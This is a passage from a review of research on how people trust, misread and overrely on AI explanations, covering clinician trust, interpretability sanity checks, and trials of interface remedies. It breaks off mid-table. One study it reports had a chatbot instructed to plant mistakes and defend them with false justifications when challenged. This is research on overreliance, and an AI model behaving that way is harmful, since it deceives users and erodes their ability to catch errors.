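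In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) observed trust developing while people used a system. Five psychologists at a Danish online clinic thought aloud as they assessed four invented patients with a model that recommends treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The screen showed the probability of each option, which questionnaire scores counted for and against it, and how uncertain the model was.

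The psychologists' trust in the model grew as it agreed with them. One psychologist noticed this and saw the problem: "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". An accuracy score could not have provided this description of false confirmation from someone who might have been experiencing it. Once the psychologists trusted the model, an occasional disagreement did not make them stop trusting it. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias.

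The model had learned from the treatments that psychologists at the same clinic had chosen for earlier patients. If they shared a habit of mistaking one condition for another, the model would probably have learned it too. Its agreement with them was therefore not independent evidence that they were right. One psychologist, however, was willing to trust the model as much as the existing system because both used the same data.

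The explanations also helped several psychologists notice an answer they had overlooked. The fourth patient, a man with a fear of bridges, had low scores on all the questionnaires. The model suggested a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to a question on which he had stated that he had one. The psychologists were surprised to find this answer and could confirm it at once in his record.

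All five psychologists objected that the model ignored what patients write in their own words. Such text can reveal a risk of suicide or show that the clinic can't help. One would accept automatic decisions to let patients through to an interview, but not to turn them away. Measuring only how often people followed the model might never have revealed these objections. But interviews record what people prefer and what they believe about themselves, so five psychologists saying that a display makes sense doesn't show that it helps them choose the right treatment.

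### Recording behaviour when the errors are known

People can't always report accurately what they did with an AI's answer, particularly if they did it quickly. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people who worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

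The researchers had instructed the chatbot to make particular mistakes, 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, and to defend them if challenged. In the summary, for example, one mistake was saying that sneezing flushes out cells, when the article said particulates. For these two tasks, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted mistakes that remained in a person's final work. For the survival task, they compared the ranking each person made with the chatbot to one made without it.

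They divided the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and had software group similar sequences of actions. Five patterns distinguished people who relied on the chatbot too much from those who did so less:

| Behaviour | High overreliance | Low overreliance | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Five or six copies a minute, often whole paragraphs, with no editing | One to three copies a minute, sometimes edited afterwards | Trip |
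| Starting work | No distinct pattern | Read the task carefully first | Article, trip |
| Consulting the answer | Went back to it for each item | Read it, then ranked the items alone | Survival |
| Editing | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text | Changed particular words and sentences | Article |
| Doubting the answer | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No distinct pattern | Survival |

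The last pattern is the most relevant to explanations, because these people suspected a mistake and asked for reasons, with questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" The chatbot then gave a false justification, and one participant reported being convinced by it. A final score would not have distinguished these people from those who copied without reading. The people who asked for reasons had made an effort but lacked a source other than the chatbot.

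The evidence for this pattern comes from only nine people. The chatbot was also instructed not to back down, which may have made it more persuasive than usual. Four of the five patterns appeared in just one task, so they may not be general signs of overreliance. The link with copying is partly automatic, since someone who pastes a whole paragraph pastes its mistakes too. The same behaviour would be efficient if the chatbot were nearly always right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or unfamiliarity with the subject could produce similar patterns.

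The recordings show how people reached a wrong answer, which most experiments leave out. But Liu and colleagues could identify overreliance only because they had planted the mistakes themselves.

### Questioning answers in real conversations

Records of real conversations have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The users had their own reasons for asking, and no researcher had altered the answers, but nobody knows which answers were right. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, taken from about 98,000 conversations. People had shared these conversations publicly or agreed to have them recorded, and most were with ChatGPT or a similar product.

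In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified 28.7% of these replies as either checking the answer, which meant asking for evidence or confirmation (such as "What is your source?"), or challenging it, which meant disputing it or offering a correction. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer.

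About 31.9% of the answers contained phrases that seemed to appeal to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A manual check suggested that about a third of these appeals were false matches, which would reduce the first figure to about 21%. Some links were probably also lost when the conversations were saved. In the records from Perplexity, a search product that cites sources, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no source attached. The gap is still large, and it matters because without a link, users can't easily check a claim that "experts agree".

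The wording of an answer had little to do with how users replied. After answers that admitted some uncertainty, the odds of checking rather than carrying on were about 10% higher, and the odds of challenging rather than carrying on were about 4% higher. Visible reasoning text was more strongly associated with challenging than with checking in the publicly shared conversations, but the reverse was true in the other collection. The collections contain different products and users, so neither result shows how reasoning text affects people in general.

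Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, users in the tenth with the most questioning checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than help with writing (5.2%).

Questioning seems to depend more on the user and the subject matter than on whether the previous answer had raised doubts. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the one before, but most of this gap came from differences between conversations. When Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, the estimates ranged from slightly negative to about 8 points, depending on the method and the length of the conversation.

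The 28.7% doesn't show that people question chatbots too little, because it doesn't measure whether they question the wrong answers or the correct ones. Suppose that 10 out of 100 answers are wrong and that users question 29. No mistakes get through if the 29 include all 10 wrong answers, but about seven do if users choose answers at random.

The records also miss much of what users do. They count someone who opens a link, searches the web or asks a colleague, and then carries on with the conversation, as having accepted the answer. They leave out anyone who stops replying because the answer was useless. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is relying on the same system to check itself, which did not help the people who asked about air on the moon.

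## Evidence that designers and researchers misread explanations

Before a doctor or an estate agent sees an explanation, someone else has chosen a method, adjusted its settings, perhaps named the patterns it found, and judged the result good enough to show. The people who build AI systems also read explanations to look for faults in their models. They can make the same mistakes as users, and their mistakes affect everyone who relies on the system.

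### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether data scientists could use explanation tools to notice the kinds of faults they meet at work. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems, built several of these into a dataset from the 1994 US census, and trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists explored a model with the help of a printed tutorial. Five used the explanation tool SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input that people can inspect.

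One fault was that the researchers had replaced the real age of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, as data scientists sometimes do when a value is missing. This made the model's predictions spike at exactly 38, and someone who took the spike as real would conclude that people are unusually likely to earn a lot at that age. Another fault was that education appeared twice under different names, which split its importance between two entries and made each look minor.

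| Problem | Data scientists who identified it |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Finding improvements from only 20 of the model's errors | 8 of 11 |
| Ages replaced with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

The researchers came close to pointing out the first two problems by asking questions such as whether the 1994 model would work well on current data. Participants had to notice the other four themselves, and did so in only 11 of 44 cases.

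Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with the tutorial, and many leaned towards deploying a model after noticing something suspicious about it. Kaur and colleagues surveyed another 197 data scientists and found this tendency even when the explanations had been manipulated to make no sense, though it was weaker among more experienced people. Seniority did little to protect doctors from AI errors, but these data scientists' experience was with models, which is closer to what the task required.

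The study by Kaur and colleagues shows that professionals can trust an explanation tool without understanding its output. The researchers attribute some of this trust to the tools being publicly available and to the charts simply being there. Everyone in the group of eleven used a tool, so the study can't show whether the tools made faults harder to find.

### Choosing between methods that disagree

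LIME and SHAP can give different numbers for the same prediction, so a developer who runs both may have to choose between them. In Krishna and colleagues' *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Practitioners often settled them with rules of thumb, because they had no principled way to tell which explanation was reliable.

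When explanation methods disagree, a developer who keeps the explanation that makes more sense may hide a real fault in the model. For example, one method might attribute a flat's high price estimate to the balcony and another to the length of the advertisement, and the developer might keep only the first. Users would then see only explanations that fit the developer's beliefs, and they would have no way of knowing this.

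LIME and SHAP measure different things, so their explanations can differ without either method being wrong. A developer who knows which measure matters has a better basis than intuition for choosing between them.

One later response, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), proposes making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of model training, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This would spare developers some choices between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, just as a physician and an AI can. The paper takes no position on how much to trust such explanations and treats them as signals to use alongside other checks.

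### Explanations of models that have learned nothing

An explanation method should give different results for a trained model and an untrained one. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, with random ones. Some methods still produced sensible-looking heatmaps. If a heatmap mostly traces the outlines in a photograph of a bird, it will highlight the bird whatever the model has learned, and it will look right to anyone who expects the model to rely on the bird. People who chose such methods by eye were judging whether the explanations were plausible rather than whether they were faithful to the model.

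Researchers have since found the same problem in newer methods, including some that examine a model's internal activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) brings these cases together and compares them with a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified places in the brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

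To reproduce the effect, the researchers took a version of the language model BERT with random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They tested whether many patterns in its internal activity correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some patterns passed the 5% significance threshold, although the model had learned nothing about films or language. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, which would remove most or all of these results.

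Probe results are harder to interpret. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as a review's verdict, from a model's internal activity. When it succeeds, they may conclude that the model has learned to represent that property. But a probe can also succeed on an untrained network with random weights, because the network's activity still carries information about its input. "Awful" and "wonderful" produce different patterns, and the probe, not the network, learns which pattern goes with which verdict.

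The proposed remedy is to repeat the analysis on many copies of the model with random weights. With B copies, the probability of doing this well without the relevant training is estimated as:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model) ÷ (B + 1)

Suppose a probe reads the verdict correctly 70% of the time from the trained model, and 8 of 100 random copies also reach 70%. Then p is 9 ÷ 101, or about 0.09. Compared with guessing, which would be right half the time, 70% looks impressive, but it is weak evidence that the model learned anything about verdicts. The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each:

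| Property the probe looked for | Compared with guessing | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict of a film review | All layers better | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech, such as noun or verb | All layers better | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | All layers better | Clearly better by the final layers |

The test measures what the trained layers add, so the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already present in the representations of the words that enter the network, and it survives the scrambling. Similarly, the representations of place names accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before the first layer processed them.

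*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A pass shows that a result depends on training, but a researcher may still misinterpret what the model learned.

### Settings that change the answer

After choosing an explanation method, a developer still has to decide how to set it up, and those choices can change the explanation. SHAP values, for example, depend on which cases the developer chooses for comparison. Methods for studying a model's internal activity involve many more such choices, and minor ones can change which parts of the model appear to perform a task. Similarly, different teams of brain researchers got different results when they analysed the same dataset to answer the same question.

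Such freedom is risky when people stop adjusting as soon as the result looks right. If ten independent settings each have a 5% chance of producing a striking pattern by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A reader who sees only the successful attempt can't tell that there were nine others.

Reporting every attempt would expose this kind of luck, but it would not help when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, which the salmon paper describes as the deeper problem. Its example is a tiny network that receives a 0 or a 1, copies it to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. If researchers switch off B, the output stays correct, so they may conclude that A produces it. If they switch off A instead, they may conclude the same about B. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one doesn't help. The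 deletion test for reasoning text had a similar flaw when the 60 metres appeared in two places.

Researchers can instead force B to be 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which would be impossible if only A mattered. Forcing A to be 1 rules out the explanation that only B matters, so only the explanation that includes both parts remains.

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state what they are trying to explain, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. If several explanations remain, they should report all of them, not just the one they happened to find. Much of this takes little computation, since some of the necessary comparisons need only a single run of the model.

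### Naming what a method finds

Some methods find patterns but leave people to interpret them. A topic model, for example, groups words that tend to occur in the same documents into lists without titles. Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, studied how people name these lists. Thirty-six people each named five lists of 25 words and explained their choices in writing. The lists came from research papers on language technology, speeches in the US Senate, or programmers' questions about software design.

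Two participants interpreted the same Senate word list differently, and each interpretation fit only some of the words. The list began with "freedom" and "religious", had "war" and "cuba" further down and ended with "cuban". One participant started from the first two words, named the list "Religious Freedom in American Government" and doubted that Cuba belonged in it. The other started from "Cuban", "America", "war" and "freedom", chose "Spanish-American War" and found the religious words confusing.

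Hingmire and colleagues explain this as anchoring. People start with the words that stand out because they are familiar or come first, and adjust too little for the others. One participant admitted that they would probably have chosen a different name if another term had been at the top. Participants also filled gaps with stereotypes. For example, a list that included "zika", "ebola", "abortion" and "planned parenthood" was named "African Aid".

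The researchers also report that people interpreted speeches from 2015 to 2017 in light of later events. In 2024, for example, one participant connected a list about Russia and Ukraine with the current war. The reasoning was anachronistic, but the name may still have been right, because the two countries were already in conflict in 2015.

The study has no correct names for comparison. It also didn't vary the order of the words, and one researcher sorted the written reasons into themes, so anchoring is a plausible interpretation rather than a measured effect. Still, the Cuban example shows how much a name can depend on who chooses it. An automatic score would not have revealed this problem, because the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo gave this list top marks for how closely its words were related, even though participants rated it less consistently than any other list.

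Researchers who study language models face the same task on a much larger scale. A sparse autoencoder separates a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, called features, each active on particular pieces of text. One feature might be active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra". There are too many features for people to label by hand, so language models write the labels and often score them too.

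*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets experts check such labels. Three researchers with experience in this field each spent about two hours on the 16,384 features of one autoencoder. They judged a small sample by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

One of the three experts read the machine-written labels before the examples of text. For one feature, this expert read the label "missing", searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and judged the label inadequate. On a closer look, the expert found the idea expressed in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the judgment. The same expert reversed two more judgments in this way. The other two experts formed their own interpretations from the examples first and did not have this problem. Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to anchoring and recommend that such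 tools present the evidence before the labels.

In the "missing" case, the expert took a correct label too literally and rejected it, which is the opposite of blind acceptance. Three reversals by one person, who chose the reading order, are also weak evidence that the order mattered. That expert's manual judgments scored 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, no worse than the others' 0.60 and 0.63. The scores compare each expert's judgments with those of one of the tool's designers, who had consulted a language model's reasons, so small differences mean little.

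Removing the experts would have caused other errors. Rules that used only automatic scores recognised 10% of the features that had no coherent pattern and passed most of the rest as well explained, while the experts and their classifiers recognised 67% to 87%. But the rules recognised 84% of the features that had good labels, compared with 55% to 75% for the experts.

### Deciding that an explanation is good

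*Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical clinician using an AI system that diagnoses metabolic disorders from scans. The system's heatmaps highlight fat in the liver, and the clinician concludes that the model has learned to recognise fatty liver. The example shows how much the reader adds to an explanation, because the heatmap marks only a location and the medical concept comes from the clinician.

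Cinà and colleagues propose turning the interpretation of an explanation into an "if A, then B" hypothesis that a computer can check. For a model that judges road safety, the hypothesis might be that if an image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, at least 80% of the attribution falls on the crossing. The simplest check is how often B holds when A does. They add two measures, one for how similar the explanations are to a typical case that fits the hypothesis, and one for how well this similarity separates the cases that fit from those that don't.

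They tested the procedure on two models with a known difference. Both answered questions about a passage, but one had been trained only on passages with the answer in the first sentence. SHAP typically placed about half of the attribution on the first sentence for that model and around 10% for the other, so the procedure could tell the biased model from the unbiased one.

It also raised doubts about an image model that judged whether a red shape was big or small compared with the shapes around it. The model was right 91.5% of the time. The correct answer depends only on the red shape, the biggest shape and the smallest, but SHAP generally gave these three together less than half of the attribution. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the model relied on irrelevant cues. This follows only if SHAP represented the model faithfully, which they acknowledge they are assuming.

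For this same model, their added measures gave good scores both to the hypothesis that the red shape receives at least 10% of the attribution and to the hypothesis that it receives less than 5% when the prediction is correct. The measures show that the explanations fall into distinguishable groups, but not how often each hypothesis is true. Someone also has to choose the hypothesis and the cut-off, so a developer could test only the ideas they expect to pass, as Wason's students did with their number puzzle. No users took part in the experiments, so it is unknown whether the procedure reduces confirmation bias in practice.

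Developers may also assume that everyone wants the kind of explanation they would want themselves. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, cite psychological studies in which people from individualist cultures, such as the United States, tended to explain behaviour by someone's beliefs or character. People from collectivist cultures, such as India and China, more often mentioned roles, norms and circumstances. Asked why a nurse helps a patient, one person might say that she is kind and another that it is her job.

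Most explanations of AI refer to factors inside the model. Peters and Carman reviewed 206 user studies published up to July 2022 and found that 88.8% tested explanations of this kind. In 93.7%, the researchers gave no sign of having considered that culture might affect the results. Only 107 studies reported where participants came from, and 87 of those had only Western participants. Yet 75 of the 107 drew conclusions about people or users in general. Most of the 34 literature reviews that Peters and Carman examined also missed the issue.

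The figure for broad conclusions comes from a strict rule, under which a single unqualified sentence such as "users prefer X" was enough. Country is also a rough substitute for culture. More importantly, none of the reviewed studies compared how people respond to the two kinds of explanation, so the predicted cultural difference in reactions to AI remains a hypothesis, as Peters and Carman acknowledge. People may not explain software's behavior the way they explain a nurse's. Even if they prefer to hear that a system chose an answer because its task is to find the most likely one, that explanation tells them very little about the model, so preferring it would not show that they understood the system better.

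### Whether human judgment can be removed

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that people cannot be taken out of the process to avoid these errors, because an explanation has to be understandable to someone. The best explanation therefore depends on the concepts that person already has and on their purpose. Someone who wants to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

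Automated methods also depend on human judgments that can mislead researchers. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder assume that the model's concepts are rarely active and combine by addition, though they may believe that their results come from the data alone. If these assumptions are wrong, the features may be misleading however carefully someone labels them. In the DECODE study, people chose the scores, the cut-offs and the language models that wrote the labels, so the automatic rules also contained human judgments.

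Different audiences want different things from an explanation. Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI*, call the idea of a good explanation largely subjective. Someone whose credit card application fails wants the reason for that decision, while a regulator may also want to know how the company designed the system and who is accountable for it. The review describes a study in which supervisory authorities considered every type of information relevant, while banks considered only some relevant.

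Some explanations are still better than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that an explanation can match a model's internal steps more or less closely, and that this is a fact about the model. The salmon paper takes a similar position. People can choose the question, the form of the answer and the measure of error, but once they have, some answers fit the model better. An estate agent may want the two main reasons for a price estimate, and an engineer may want all 50. Both lists can be accurate, but "balconies are worth 15,000" is a misreading of the attribution for either audience.

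Hingmire and colleagues propose "topic cards", which would help others check these judgments. A card would record why someone needed the topics, who named them, that person's background and reasons, and any instructions given to a language model. The names could still be wrong, and people may not know what really influenced their choices. But a reader who saw from a card that the name "Spanish-American War" began with the word "Cuban" could look for that war in the speeches.

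## Trials of ways to improve how people use explanations

People misuse explanations for different reasons, and researchers have tried a different remedy for each. A remedy can look successful just because it makes people reject more answers, both right and wrong. Suppose an AI answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and people accept 90% of both its right and its wrong answers. They accept 18 wrong answers and reject 8 right ones. If a warning lowers both acceptance rates to 70%, they accept 14 wrong answers but reject 24 right ones. If a better explanation lowers only the acceptance rate for wrong answers, to 50%, they accept 10 wrong answers and still reject 8 right ones.

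The warning and the better explanation both reduce overreliance, but only the explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Measuring relative self-reliance (RSR) and relative AI reliance (RAIR) would show the difference, because the warning would probably lead people to reject more wrong advice, which raises RSR, but also more correct advice, which lowers RAIR.

### Making people think before they accept

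Doctors sometimes interrupt a hasty judgment by using a checklist or making themselves rule out an alternative diagnosis. Psychologists call these devices cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on AI advice with 199 online participants.

The participants saw photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each one by giving its carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

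In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. These are the results for picking the ingredient to replace. The row for correct suggestions is calculated from the other two, so it is approximate:

| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
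|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI's suggestion wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's suggestion right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The forcing designs reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%, while acceptance of right suggestions fell by only about 5 percentage points. The designs therefore seem to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as making them rely less on the AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so the small loss on right suggestions cancelled the large gain on wrong ones. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, forcing would raise accuracy from 40% to 47%. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy from about 66% to 63%.

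Even with forcing, people who had the AI did much worse than people without it on the questions the AI got wrong. Results did not differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting or asking.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the average ratings support this only weakly. On five-point scales, the forcing designs scored 3.62 for preference and 3.72 for trust, compared with 3.78 and 3.91 for immediate advice, and neither difference was statistically significant. People did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. The main evidence for the claim is that participants who liked and trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation could also arise if trusting people follow an AI more, whatever the design.

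The researchers also compared people with a high and a low need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers that named both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to about 6% in the low group. Only the first increase was significant, and Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing may widen the gap between the groups. But the two groups had similar gains in picking the right ingredient (21 and 17 points), and judging by the published standard errors, the difference between their gains in fully correct answers could be due to chance. The high group trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice, while the low group did not.

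### Making checking worth the effort

People may skip an explanation because reading it isn't worth their while. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. The idea can be put as a rule. Checking is worthwhile if

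(chance that the AI is wrong) × (chance that checking corrects the mistake) × (value of a right answer) > cost of checking

Suppose someone has to find the exit of a maze. A right answer earns 100 points, the AI is right 80% of the time, and each second of effort costs the person half a point. Anyone who solves the maze or checks the explanation gets the right answer. With these invented figures, the choices are worth:

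| Situation | Accept the AI's answer | Solve the maze alone | Check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze (20 seconds), easy explanation (20 seconds) | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Hard maze (180 seconds), easy explanation (20 seconds) | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Hard maze (180 seconds), hard explanation (60 seconds) | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| The same, with the reward doubled | 160 | 110 | 170 |

In the easy maze, the explanation makes no difference, because people would do best to solve the maze themselves with or without it. In the hard maze, people would accept the AI's answer if they had no explanation. An easy explanation makes checking the answer the best choice, but a hard one does so only if the reward increases.

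Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning in five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people relied on the AI's wrong answers as often with explanations as without them. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, and they reduced it more when they were easier to understand. Overreliance also fell when people were paid more for accuracy. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or that came with hard tasks.

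This could account for many disappointing results elsewhere. If answering a question requires reading a short passage, an explanation that takes just as long to read saves no effort. By the same rule, forcing might also work partly because someone who has to wait 30 seconds for the advice saves less time by not thinking.

But mazes are a favourable case, because anyone with enough patience can check whether an exit is the right one. A neurosurgeon may be unable to confirm an AI's diagnosis from a patch of colour on a brain scan, however long they look at it. The second term of the rule is then close to zero, so making the explanation easier to read or paying people more will not help much.

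People can weigh the effort of checking against its benefit and still be biased, because they rely on their own estimate of how often the AI is wrong. In the hard maze with the easy explanation, checking takes effort equivalent to 10 points and gains 20 on average. Someone who believes that the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, perhaps because it has agreed with them so far, expects to gain only 5 and skips the check. If the AI really is wrong that rarely, skipping is the best choice under these figures, but the person will miss its remaining mistakes.

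### Giving evidence for and against each option

Most explanations are meant to justify an answer the system has already given. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed an alternative, evaluative AI, in which the system doesn't recommend anything. It might show a doctor that two diseases are plausible, along with the findings for and against each, and leave the doctor to decide which to investigate. Miller argues that this is closer to how people make decisions, since they first narrow down the options and then look for the pros and cons of those that remain.

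This approach takes more effort than following a recommendation, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that people may prefer the easier option. The paper considers the approach best suited to experts who have time to explore the options in high-stakes decisions. Miller also accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Towards the New XAI*, using the weight of evidence, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Suppose 60% of expensive houses have a garage and 20% of other houses do. A garage is then three times as likely if the house is expensive, so it is evidence for a high price. The display includes this comparison, which people tend to leave out when they judge evidence themselves.

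Participants classified houses as low-, medium- or high-priced. With this system, they were more accurate and relied less on the model than with a recommendation, or with an explanation but no recommendation. They also rejected correct output slightly more often than people who saw recommendations. Because accuracy rose, the system did more than make people sceptical.

A second trial found no such benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked people to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about them. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's estimate, SHAP values sorted into evidence for and against, both, or, in the evaluative AI condition, two buttons that revealed the evidence on request.

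Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6, depending on their accuracy. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better. An estimate of 80% that a person earns more than the median scores 0.04 if they do and 0.64 if they do not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Evaluative AI did not significantly improve decisions, and people engaged only superficially with the evidence.

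Several differences between the trials could explain the conflict. Le and colleagues used six facts about each house and showed some evidence by default, whereas Kornowicz used 20 facts and hid the evidence until people asked for it. By the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, hidden evidence takes more effort to use. Accuracy measured from four decisions per person is also noisy.

Neither trial closely resembles the doctor choosing between diseases. With only two possible answers, evidence for a high income is also evidence against a low one. A reader can also largely reconstruct the recommendation the designer removed by adding up the SHAP values in the two columns. A better test would use several options, each with evidence that a specialist could assess independently.

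### Sources, contradictions and warnings

Language models usually give a reason with an answer even if nobody asks for one. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the reason is missing, and when the answer comes with links to sources. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Four of Theta's answers were right and four were wrong. The last column is calculated from the other two:

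| Shown with Theta's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Three sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answers accepted more wrong ones than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations made people accept more of both. Adding sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The increase for right answers could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects is unlikely to be. Of the additions tested, sources are therefore the best candidate for helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

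The best choice still depends on how often the assistant is right. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 69% with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both.

Only 119 of the 308 participants ever opened a source, and people opened one in about a quarter of the cases where sources were available. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none and 19.5% for people without sources. The people who opened a source may have been more careful anyway, and most of them still gave the wrong answer. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people also spent longer on questions with sources (1.39 minutes) than on those without (0.89 minutes).

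These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. In practice, a source may be irrelevant or misread, and the dermatologists who used CORA saw support for half of its wrong answers.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. The one about Brazil stated that more than two-thirds of South America's people live there, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Three questions are also too few to separate the effect of the contradictions from that of the subject matter.

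A general warning that the AI can make mistakes takes less effort to add than any of these measures, but it doesn't make answers easier to check or show which ones to doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds such warnings weak. In one study it describes, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In another study it describes, this helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately in three tasks.

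Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried a more specific warning in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Forty-eight people without legal expertise made parole decisions without the AI, with its recommendations, and with the recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Their decisions were less biased with the chart than without the AI, but only marginally fairer than with the recommendations alone. The researchers had balanced the recommendations, so following them may have made decisions fairer. The bias figures were random, so they couldn't help anyone identify a bad recommendation.

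### Reasoning text in labelled steps

Long reasoning text is hard to check because readers have to remember earlier steps while judging later ones. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompted a model to write its reasoning as self-contained steps, each with a labelled goal, its assumptions and a partial result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on. They could also correct mistakes, and the model would continue from the corrected step.

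Eighty people checked the model's solutions to four school maths problems, two of them wrong. Some saw the labelled steps and the others saw ordinary reasoning text:

| | Labelled steps | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
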